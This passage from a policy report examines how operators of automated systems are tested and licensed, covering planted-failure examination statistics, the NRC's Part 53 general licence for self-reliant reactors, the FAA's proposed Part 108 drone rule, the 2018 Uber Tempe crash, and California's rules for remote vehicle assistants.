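These measures do not interrupt the operator or depend on a trainer's opinion, but each can mislead. An operator who opens one correct display and nothing else gets 100% for order and only 20% for content. Experienced operators may also have several good ways to investigate. An operator can also open the right display without taking it in, as some of Reichenbach's students did. An examiner should base the pass on whether the operator reached a sound decision in time, and use the record of displays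 to find out why someone failed.

### How much one examination can show

If an examiner secretly plants four failures in a simulator session, a mediocre operator could catch all four by luck. Someone who catches only half of all failures has a 6% chance of doing so.

If a candidate catches all n planted failures, the lowest detection rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

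If a candidate catches four out of four failures, the test shows with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is at least about 47%. To show a rate of at least 90%, the candidate must catch 29 out of 29, because someone with a true rate of 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. Showing 95% takes 59 out of 59. If the examiner allows one miss, showing 90% takes 46 failures.

A longer test protects the public better but fails more good operators.

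| Operator's true detection rate | Passes 4 out of 4 | Passes 29 out of 29 | Passes 46 with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 81% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 96% | 75% | 92% |

The short test passes 40% of operators who miss 20% of failures, while the 29-failure test rejects 25% of operators who miss only 1% of failures.

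A short test still helps screen out very weak candidates. Suppose that 80% of candidates catch 95% of failures and the rest catch only half. Among those who catch all four failures in a test, the share of weak candidates falls from 20% to about 2%. But if the weaker group catches 80% of failures, it makes up 11% of those who pass.

These calculations assume that all the failures test the same ability, which is often untrue. Bahner's students, for example, got better at noticing missed alarms but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, so a good score on one kind of failure is poor evidence about the other. If an examiner divides 30 planted failures equally among five kinds and the candidate catches them all, the six successes on each kind show only that the candidate's success rate for that kind is above about 61%. Candidates also expect failures during an examination, so they probably do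 better than they would at work. The examiner has to count false alarms too, as with any planted fault.

### Assessment during ordinary work

A test with 29 failures in one day would be unrealistic, because a failure every quarter of an hour would keep the candidate from settling into the routine in which people stop checking. If each failure came at an unpredictable moment in its own two-hour watch, the examination would take 58 hours. Testing a hundred candidates a year would take 5,800 hours, but a simulator that runs 12 hours a day for 300 days a year is available for only 3,600.

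An operating organisation can spread the same test over years. One planted failure a month gives 60 over the five-year life of a British certificate. Catching 58 of them would show a detection rate of at least about 90%, and catching all 60 would show at least 95%. Some would fall on night shifts and busy days, when the operator was not expecting a test. The planted failures would also help train the operator.

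Remote centres may be able to do this more easily than most workplaces, because their operators already see everything through a screen. The centre could add a simulated vessel to the real ones that an operator supervises and let it drift off course or lose a sensor. Nothing the operator did to the simulated vessel could endanger a real ship, but a colleague would have to cover the real vessels during the exercise. Twelve 15-minute exercises a year would take three hours of the operator's time and three of the colleague's. Other work would include writing new scenarios before operators hear about the old ones. Operators who distrust the purpose of the exercises may see them as a trap, particularly if they can lose their job for one miss.

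A long record can mislead, because results from four years ago are little guide to the ability of an operator whose skill has since faded. But a single year provides only 12 results, and catching all 12 shows only that the operator's catch rate is above 78%. An assessor should therefore consider recent misses as well as the total. Three misses in a given block of eight would be a reason to retrain an operator, since someone who catches 90% would do that badly less than 4% of the time. If the assessor checks every possible block of eight, such runs will turn up by chance more often, so the first response should then be another test.

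The evidence about a whole centre builds up much faster. If 40 operators each face one planted failure a month and together catch 456 of 480 in a year, their average detection rate is 95%, give or take two percentage points. But an operating organisation that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy, so the regulator, or an independent assessor it appoints, should choose some of the failures.

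The entry examination can then be short. Candidates should demonstrate each essential action at least once, and the examination should screen out those who are clearly unready. The certificate should stay valid only while the operator's results at work remain good.

### A specimen test

The Energy Institute recommends starting with the critical tasks, working out what competence they require, and then writing standards that an assessor can measure. Its guidance covers routine, infrequent, abnormal and emergency tasks. For supervising automation, the most important tasks are the credited human actions in the safety analysis.

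The table applies this to an imaginary 20-metre unmanned survey vessel whose operator also watches a second one. A real operating organisation would take the actions and time limits from its own analysis.

| Credited human action | What to test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the vessel if the software fails to avoid another ship | A silent failure during an ordinary watch | The vessel is in a safe state before the deadline in the safety analysis |
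| Reject a dangerous recommendation | The software proposes a turn that the radar shows to be unsafe | The operator refuses it and names the contrary evidence |
| Detect a false position | The satellite position drifts slowly, with no alarm | The operator confirms the error by another method before the vessel leaves its safe area |
| Suspend work when the data link weakens | Bandwidth falls gradually during a survey | The operator stops the job while still able to control the vessel |
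| Steer by hand when the automation cannot | Manual control with a realistic delay on the link | The vessel is steady on a safe course; touching the controls in time is not enough |
| Take control from another workstation | A handover that omits one important fault | The operator finds the fault and confirms who has control |
| Deal with two vessels that need help | Both call within a minute | The operator makes the more urgent one safe first and checks that the other can wait |
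| Return the vessel to service after a safe state | The original fault is still present | The operator finds it and does not restart |
| Respond correctly after a software update | A situation that the new version handles differently | The operator predicts what the software will do and acts accordingly |

Each row tests an action under the conditions in which the safety analysis relies on it. If the analysis credits an action that has no row, nobody has checked whether operators can do it. A row for an action the analysis doesn't credit may be left over from manual control, and the regulator should ask whether to drop it. Some of these rows should stay, because a risk calculation can overlook actions that matter.

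The pass mark should come from the same analysis. If the vessel is acceptably safe even when operators miss one silent failure in ten, a few years of planted failures can show whether they meet that standard. If it is safe only when they miss fewer than one in a thousand, proving that one operator meets the standard would take about 250 years at one planted failure a month. In that case, the designers would have to change the vessel so that its safety depends less on the operator.

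## When can an individual licence be dropped?

An operator's test should cover the human actions that the safety analysis relies on. If the analysis relies on none, the examiner has little left to test, and the regulator has to decide whether the operator still needs a personal licence. In the United States, the NRC's new reactor rule, Part 53, lets staff hold a licence simply because of the job they do, but only at plants that meet five design criteria. The FAA's proposed drone rule, Part 108, would apply to a whole category of flying. It would require no pilot certificate from the people supervising the aircraft and would hold the operating organisation responsible.

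### What the reactor has to prove

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional, as the law firm's note Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* points out, so developers can still apply under the older rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides Part 53 plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can limit the harm from an accident without help from its operators. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent". To join the first class, a plant must meet all five criteria that eCFR gives in section 53.800:

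1. The plant meets the rule's safety limits without any credited human action.
2. The risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, shows acceptable results for every analysed event without human action.
3. The designers' division of work between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds to those events using only features that a credible human error cannot disable, and no equipment failure would credibly require someone to operate the plant by hand.
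5. The plant needs no important human action to achieve adequate defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection, so that safety never rests on one layer alone.

The fourth criterion concerns accidents that operators might cause. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because a misleading instrument led them to believe that the reactor had too much. A plant does not qualify if turning off the wrong pump would make it unsafe, even if it would stay safe with nobody in the control room.

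Several of the NRC's replies to public comments on the rule, published in March 2026, show how strictly it means to apply the criteria (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted a time limit, so that a plant could qualify if it stayed safe for 72 hours without intervention. The NRC refused. The plant has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. A reactor that is safe for three days but then needs someone to refill a water tank still depends on that person.

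The NRC relaxed the fifth criterion. Its draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which one commenter called excessive. The NRC agreed that operators might usefully add a layer and did not want to discourage that. The final wording excludes only *important* human actions.

Another commenter asked the NRC to name "digital software/controls" as an accepted way of meeting the fourth criterion. The rule lists two ways: inherent characteristics, such as a reaction that slows as the fuel heats up, and engineered protections against human failures. The NRC declined to add software because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms". Elsewhere in the same replies, it allows applicants to meet the criteria through automation, so software isn't barred. But showing that software runs the plant isn't enough to qualify, because the agency's test is whether safe operation relies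 on the operator, and a highly automated plant may still rely on one.

### A licence that comes with the job

At most American reactors, an operator applies for a licence and the NRC decides whether to grant it. Operators at self-reliant plants do not apply, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* automatically gives a general licence to anyone whose job may involve handling the reactor's controls. The licence covers only the plants where that person works. It also allows the holder to direct other operators, so these plants have no separate senior licence.

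The NRC had a legal reason for this unusual arrangement. One commenter suggested that it just accept an employer's certification of its operators. The NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act would not allow this, because the Act requires the agency to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. The general licence satisfies the Act without requiring individual applications.

Much of the old system remains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the operating organisation to base its training on a job analysis and to get the NRC's approval for its training and examination programmes before using them. Trainees must handle the controls of the real plant or of a sufficiently accurate simulator, then take an examination that samples the knowledge and skills the job requires. According to the NRC, they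 must pass it before taking up the position.

Operators also have to requalify, at an interval that the organisation proposes and the NRC approves. Anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. The organisation must also keep operators proficient, but the rule does not prescribe a number of shifts. The NRC says operators may use a simulator for this, which individually licensed operators under Part 53 may not do. This approach could suit the job better than a rule that counts hours on shift.

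The Code of Federal Regulations lets the NRC suspend one operator's general licence without closing the plant. Grounds include breaking the rules, endangering the plant, using illegal drugs and refusing a drug or alcohol test. Operators must report a felony conviction within 30 days. One commenter wanted them to report an arrest, but the NRC kept "conviction" because a person is presumed innocent until convicted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), every plant must also run a fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as drugs, alcohol and fatigue. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to revise the fitness-for-duty requirements, partly to reduce the burden on the industry.

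The table compares the general licence with the traditional licence under Part 55 and with the individual licence that Part 53 keeps for interaction-dependent plants.

| | Individual licence, Part 55 | Individual licence, Part 53 | General licence, Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person obtains it | Applies to the NRC | Applies to the NRC | Passes the employer's programme and takes the job |
| Initial examination | Employer may write and grade the written part; the NRC gives the operating test | Employer gives and grades an examination that the NRC has approved | Employer gives and grades it under an approved programme |
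| Medical examination | Every two years | Required | Not required |
| Requalification | Cycle of at most 24 months, with an annual operating test | Examination at least every 24 months | Interval set in the approved programme |
| Expiry | After six years | After six years | None while the person holds the job |

The eCFR text of Part 55 lets the employer grade the written part of the initial examination. The NRC therefore overstates the contrast with the general licence when it describes Part 55 as requiring the agency to give and grade every initial examination. The main requirement the general licence removes is the operating test in front of a government examiner.

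But that test also disappears for individually licensed operators under Part 53, whose plants do rely on them in an accident. The NRC still approves each of their examinations in advance and issues the licence, but the employer decides who has passed. This change does not depend on whether the plant can stay safe without operator action, and it is harder to justify than the general licence. If a safety analysis depends on an operator opening a valve in time, an examiner from outside the company should see that operator do it.

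Some in the industry thought the NRC had kept too many requirements. The Nuclear Energy Institute saw no significant reduction in paperwork. The NRC answered that these plants would not have to handle medical examinations, licence applications or renewals, and estimated that each plant would save about $2 million. The developer Shepherd Power considered the simulator requirements excessive for people with no safety function, and wanted to train them under the more general rules for plant staff. The NRC refused because those rules do not require NRC approval of the training.

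The reactor developer Radiant imagined going further, with unlicensed staff who would choose among preset operating states and leave the details to the machine. The NRC says this may be permissible if what they use does not count as a reactor control, and if a licensed operator is monitoring the plant whenever an action could affect the nuclear reaction. A button that tells software to raise the power would need careful classification, because pressing it changes the reaction even though the person doing so does not move a control rod directly.

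### Drones without pilots

Someone who flies a small commercial drone in the United States normally needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires a knowledge test. The operating organisation also needs permission, granted case by case, to fly the drone beyond the pilot's sight. On 7 August, the FAA (2025) proposed replacing these permissions with general rules for low-altitude flights. The rules would cover package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses, with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg).

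The proposal divides the pilot's responsibilities between two new positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the organisation's flights, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee particular flights and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, though both would have to pass a government security check.

Instead, the FAA would authorise the organisation at one of two levels. A permit would cover smaller or less risky operations. For example, a delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones of at most 55 pounds each, and a surveying company could have up to 25 of at most 110 pounds each. Organisations that wanted to exceed the limits for their kind of work would need a certificate. They would face closer scrutiny and have to run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and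 correcting hazards before they cause accidents.

The FAA's main argument for dropping the pilot certificate is automation. These aircraft would fly planned routes by themselves, and the coordinator would give simple commands instead of steering. Much of a pilot's traditional skill would therefore be irrelevant. The coordinator would need knowledge specific to the system, which the organisation is well placed to teach. The organisation also decides how many aircraft to fly, where, and with what software, so the FAA would make it responsible for the results. Finally, the FAA wants operations to be "scalable", which is difficult if every aircraft needs its own pilot.

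The rule is not yet in force. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 8 December, the day after the deadline set by Congress. The final version may differ from the proposal.

| | Self-reliant reactor, Part 53 | Drone beyond sight, proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be shown about the design | The NRC must find that safety does not depend on operators, under five criteria | The manufacturer declares that the aircraft meets standards the FAA has accepted |
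| Who trains the staff | The operating organisation, under a programme the NRC approves | The operating organisation, with closer FAA oversight if it holds a certificate |
| Who examines them | The operating organisation; the NRC may attend | The operating organisation; no FAA pilot examination |
| Who is answerable | The organisation, and each operator under the general licence | The organisation, chiefly through its operations supervisor |
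| What the regulator can withdraw | The plant's licence, or one operator's general licence | The organisation's permit or certificate |

Both agencies move responsibility from the person to the organisation, but they ask for different evidence first. The NRC asks what would happen if the operators did nothing or did the wrong thing. The FAA's proposal has no equivalent of the five criteria, but a flight coordinator might still have to notice that a drone is drifting towards a road and order it to land. If the flight is safe only because the coordinator does that, the coordinator is performing a credited human action, whether or not it is documented as one.

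The drone proposal also relies more on what the manufacturer declares. Boeing's description of the 737 MAX showed how a regulator can accept light training because it does not know what the software does. A declaration that a drone meets a published standard is narrower than Boeing's claim and easier to check, but the standard can cover only what its writers thought to include.

A lower standard of proof may be reasonable where the possible harm is small. A 55-pound drone can kill someone but can't contaminate a district. The heaviest aircraft allowed would weigh 24 times as much and carry 24 times the energy at the same speed. That may not matter over an empty field, but over houses a regulator would need stronger evidence that the drone could come down safely without help, or a stronger check on the person expected to help it.

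### When employers examine their own staff

An operating organisation that grades its own operators has a reason to pass them, because training a replacement takes time and an empty position may stop the work. The NRC relies on approving the examination method and checking afterwards that the organisation followed it. An NRC representative may attend the examinations, and the organisation must keep each operator's examinations, answers and grades for as long as that person works there.

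The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to drop the requirement to keep operators' exam answers, noting that the US Navy does not keep them in its qualification records. The NRC refused because it may need the answers for an audit. They are valuable evidence because an inspector can re-mark them. If an organisation wrongly passed 10% of its operators, re-marking 20 randomly chosen papers would give an 88% chance of finding at least one wrongful pass (1 − 0.9²⁰), while re-marking five would give only a 41% chance.

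The same check is harder for a simulator exercise. A grading sheet may record that the operator "responded correctly" without showing how long they hesitated or whether the instructor gave a hint. Operating organisations could record exercises and the plant data so that an outside examiner could regrade a sample. This would restore some of the independence lost by dropping the government's operating test, and would cost far less than sending an examiner to every session.

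Under the drone proposal, the FAA would have less to inspect, particularly at organisations with permits. It could look at training records and accident reports, but it would not itself have tested any of the staff. A small organisation may employ only a few coordinators, perhaps trained by the same person who supervises them. A poor instructor could then train them all badly, and the organisation might have no one able to notice.

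### Losing an independent professional

A personal licence can also help an operator resist an employer. A pilot who refuses to fly in bad weather can cite the pilot in command's legal duty and the risk of losing an FAA certificate. A coordinator with no certificate has less to cite, so refusing an order to fly drones may look like ordinary disobedience.

New York's state energy agency, NYSERDA, objected to the general licence for reactor operators because it wanted them to hold the same kind of licence as other operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC replied that they do hold a licence, although nobody issues it individually, and that their minimal effect on safety justifies less oversight. That answers the medical point reasonably well, since a sudden illness matters less when the reactor doesn't need the operator. But the NRC did not address whether operators will speak up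 if their licence depends entirely on their job.

However, the nuclear rule takes away less independence than it seems to. The traditional Part 55 licence is already tied to one employer, so reactor operators never had a credential they could use at any plant in the country. Pilots, by contrast, own their certificates and keep them when they change airlines, so replacing a pilot with an uncertified coordinator is a larger change.

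The regulator also loses track of individuals. Self-reliant plants must send the NRC a list of their operators once a year, but they need not report when someone leaves or moves to another job. An operator dismissed for carelessness in February could start at another self-reliant plant in March without anyone telling the NRC. The FAA would have even less information about a coordinator who never applied for anything. A staff register that gave the reasons for any removal on safety grounds would address this without bringing back individual examinations.

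Other rules can provide some of what a licence provides. A regulator could forbid an operating organisation from punishing anyone who stops an operation on safety grounds, and give staff a confidential way to report pressure. Such rules protect an unlicensed coordinator as well as a licensed pilot, but they work only if the coordinator knows enough to recognise a reason to stop.

### The event nobody analysed

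The most serious objection is that a plant may face events its safety analysis leaves out. The second and fourth criteria for a self-reliant plant refer to analysed events, so a plant could meet both and still be unprepared for something else. One commenter, Romney Duffey, asked the NRC how much redundancy a plant needs, given that risk assessments are limited and their scenarios incomplete. The NRC answered that it would judge each design's defence in depth case by case, so much depends on the quality of each review.

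In an imaginary small reactor, software runs the cooling pumps and shuts the reactor down if either of two sensors shows too high a temperature. Analysts have examined the failure of each sensor, pump and power supply, and the software is safe in every case. They believe the two sensors have separate power supplies, but during a repair, a contractor connects both to the same one. A year later, the voltage dips, the pumps slow down, and both sensors freeze at their last normal reading. Because the software still receives normal readings, it does not shut the reactor down.

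In one version of this plant, the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, and the remaining heat escapes through the reactor's wall into the surrounding air. The plant stays safe despite the frozen sensors, an event nobody foresaw, because its protection does not depend on recognising what has gone wrong. This is a good reason for the NRC to treat inherent characteristics differently from software. Even natural protection has limits, though, because the heat may not escape if a flood blocks the air passages.

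In another version, only the software can prevent the fuel from overheating, so someone has to notice the problem. There may be clues, such as lower electricity output than expected or a worker's report that a pipe is unusually hot. An operator who understands how heat, flow and power are related could see from these that the temperature reading must be wrong, but one who has learned only the approved procedures might not.

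The NRC's final rule requires licensed operators at both classes of plant to be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. This is a sensible precaution for a plant that is supposed to need no operator, and it will be enough if the reactor cools itself after shutdown. If someone also has to open a valve, the operator may have no instructions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires emergency operating procedures only if the organisation has developed them for human actions in analysed events, and a self-reliant plant may have none.

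Part 53 also requires that operators on shift have access to someone with a technical degree who can help when neither training nor procedures cover the situation. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a degree was unnecessary, but the NRC kept the requirement, citing a 1989 policy that operators need access to a person with "an innate understanding" of how the whole plant behaves. The engineer may be somewhere else, as long as the operators can reach them. That could work well for a fault that develops over hours, but the engineer can't help until an operator realises that something is wrong and calls.

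An individual licence might have helped, because a Part 55 examination covers reactor theory, which an operator would need to spot the contradiction. But a licence does not ensure that a person can use that knowledge under pressure, as Casner's licensed pilots showed when their airspeed readings were false. An operating organisation could include false readings and contradictory evidence in its own examination, and the NRC could refuse to approve a programme that leaves them out. Testing operators this way matters more than licensing each one separately.

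Operators can also turn an unfamiliar event into an accident, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Suppose that unanalysed events occur at a rate *u*, that the plant survives a share *q* of them unaided, and that operators prevent harm in a share *s* of the rest. The rate of accidents from such events is then

u(1 − q)(1 − s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u* is one in 1,000 years at each plant, *q* is 95% and *s* is 30%. Each plant would then have about 3.5 such accidents in 100,000 years. Better operators who raise *s* to 50% would reduce this to 2.5, though *s* is negative if operators tend to make matters worse. A better design that survives 99% of the events unaided would reduce it to 0.7, even with the weaker operators. This is why money spent on a more forgiving design may do more good than money spent on licensing, and why operators still matter where the design is not forgiving.

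Nobody can measure *u* for a new design before it enters service, and estimating it from operating experience is slow. If ten plants run for ten years without an unanalysed event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than about once in 33 years at each plant. A regulator that drops individual licences on the strength of an analysis therefore relies for decades on the analysts' ability to foresee events. A more cautious regulator could start with government examiners at the first few plants of each design and withdraw the examiners as evidence accumulates.

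Drones will gather experience much faster, because a large fleet can fly thousands of times a day. But they will meet problems that certifying their supervisors would not solve. Under the FAA's proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in many places have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. A helicopter pilot whose transmitter has failed may not see a small drone in time to avoid it, and a coordinator watching a map many miles away won't see the helicopter either.

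Ryan reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid other aircraft whether or not those aircraft broadcast. That would address the danger directly, whereas a coordinator with a pilot certificate would still have no way of seeing the helicopter. The FAA reopened the comment period on this part of its proposal in January 2026. It has not yet published the final rule, so it has not formally answered the more than one million comments on the proposal.

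A regulator can reasonably drop the individual licence when the system reaches a safe state without human help and its protection does not depend on someone having foreseen the fault. Staff should still be able to stop it with one simple action, and stopping must be safe. A reactor that cools itself after shutdown can meet these conditions. A light drone over farmland probably can too, since it can land almost anywhere. A heavy drone over a town cannot simply stop, and neither can a plant that needs its pumps after shutdown. For those systems, someone independent of the employer should examine the people who may have to act.

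The decision also has to be reversible. Part 53 requires the operating organisation to ensure that its plant continues to meet the five criteria, so a modification that makes safety depend on an operator would end the plant's special status. The plant would then need individually licensed staff and might have none. Before approving a general licence, the NRC should ask how long the organisation would take to train and license replacements, and whether the reactor could stay shut down until they were ready.

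## Who needs a licence when the vehicle drives itself?

A reactor that cools itself after shutdown can run without individually licensed operators because stopping it is safe. A driverless car can also stop itself, but stopping in a traffic lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine may create a new danger. Companies that run driverless cars therefore employ people to assist the cars remotely, and regulators have to decide which skills those people must demonstrate. Supervising a partly automated car is harder, but its owner usually doesn't have to demonstrate any new skills.

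### Four jobs, two of them in the car

People do four different jobs around vehicles that drive themselves some or all of the time.

| Role | What the person does | What California requires |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | Watches the road while software steers and controls the speed | An ordinary driving licence |
| Safety driver of a test vehicle | Sits at the wheel, watches software that is still under development, and takes over when it goes wrong | A licence held for three years, a good driving record, the company's course and a state permit |
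| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates from elsewhere | Much the same as for a safety driver, plus certification by the company for each task |
| Remote assistant | Answers the software's questions or suggests what to do, while the software drives | Any valid driving licence and the company's training |

A driver in the car may have only a few seconds to act, often without an alarm. Partly automated cars, which engineers class as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, depend on the driver at every moment. The software in a driverless car must be able to stop the car without help, and a remote assistant usually responds to a request from a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

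### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the safety driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
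|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
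| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its software had tracked her for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside marked crossings.

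Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. If hard braking could only make the crash less severe, the car would slow gently and sound an alarm. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

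The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking system on, assuming that the system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

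The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final long glance lasted about five seconds, while the car travelled roughly 100 metres.

NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. That leaves little margin, since the average takeover in simulator studies takes 2.7 seconds. But a driver who was watching the road, with hands over the wheel as Uber required, should respond faster than someone who has to look up from another task. Even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

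### What the safety driver's training left out

The safety driver had completed at least three weeks of training. Uber's course included classroom lessons, emergency handling on a closed track, and supervised work on public roads. Trainees learned the software's limitations and practised avoiding motorised dummies that moved into the road. They also had to pass a written test and a driving test. The driver had since completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

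The investigators concluded that her licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash, so a harder entry examination would probably have made no difference. She knew how to take over, but she wasn't watching the road. The investigators called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, although watching a programme at work is also a deliberate breach of the rules.

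Uber's in-car camera could not capture the driver's phone, but it recorded her repeated downward glances, and a supervisor who watched a few minutes of this trip would probably have noticed them. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

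Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for this work and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining driver had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the cars to 25 mph. It installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift at the wheel and had to requalify every year. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions. These changes addressed the driver's attention and the car's dependence on it, which more classroom training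 could not have done.

California's current rules for safety drivers would address only some of these problems. They require behind-the-wheel instruction, defensive driving practice and ongoing checks of drivers' records. They do not specifically require a second person in the car or a camera that monitors the driver's attention. The state does ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and state reviewers could use it to ask how a company will keep its drivers attentive.

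Safety drivers can also hide weaknesses in the software by working around them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews that Chu and colleagues held with 26 safety drivers, who coped with faulty software by taking over early and relying on tips from coworkers. California used to require companies to report precautionary takeovers. It now requires reports only of takeovers that respond to a system failure, because it found that the broader reports gave little insight into safety. The change removes many routine events from the data, but it could also remove early takeovers that a driver makes every day at the same bad junction, so companies should keep their own record of those cases.

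### California's rules for people who help from a distance

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, and some provisions took effect later. The testing article in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets different requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A separate article governs commercial service.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
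|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one point for the listed violations, no blame for a crash that injured or killed someone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Training | Basic course and assessment, then certification by the company for each type of task | Basic course and assessment, then certification by the company for each type of request |
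| Records | Company keeps a current list of who may do which tasks | Company keeps a current list of who may answer which requests |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific requirement |

Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also obey limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. Remote drivers and assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it stopped. Companies must explain how they decide the number of assistants to have available, but the state sets no minimum per vehicle.

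The California DMV originally proposed a permit for assistants too. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea because assistants don't drive and the permit's main purpose is to let the state oversee driving records. It also thought individual permits would be a burden because assistants may change jobs often.

The first reason is fairly strong, because someone with a spotless driving record can still misjudge a scene on a screen. The second is weaker, because high turnover means more inexperienced staff. A staff register could track dismissals without individual permits, as with reactor operators at self-reliant plants. But neither a permit nor a register would show whether an assistant gives good advice, and California leaves that assessment to the company. The certification by type of request is a useful start, since a person who can safely choose a detour may not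 be ready to deal with a crash.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can employ remote staff abroad. A foreign licence shows that someone has learned to drive, but not that they know California's road signs and traffic laws, so the company's training has to cover those.

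### How many assistants the companies employ

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. None of the seven would disclose how often these staff intervene, according to his office. Their answers also showed that qualifications, response times and network delays differed between companies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the companies seem to decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe.

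Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (*Advice not control*, 2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle will be on the road at once.

These figures cannot show how much help the cars need. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 staff hours a week. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each of those hours. If a request takes two minutes and assistants are busy all the time, there could be a request every 11 miles. If assistants are busy only 1% of the time, there is a request about every 1,100 miles. A regulator needs to know how many requests there are, how long they take and how many arrive at once.

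A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why the last of these matters. Traffic signals failed, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Even at two minutes per stop, 70 assistants working at once would have needed about 45 minutes to handle them all. Waymo has since updated its software to handle failed signals better. This probably helps more than hiring extra staff, because it reduces the number of cars that need help at once.

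Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. However, answering promptly won't clear the road if that person has 50 other cars to move.

Axios reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff. The assistants in the Philippines must have a Philippine driving licence, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. Waymo checks all its assistants' driving histories and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks can exclude unsuitable people, but they do not measure how often an assistant gives the right answer.

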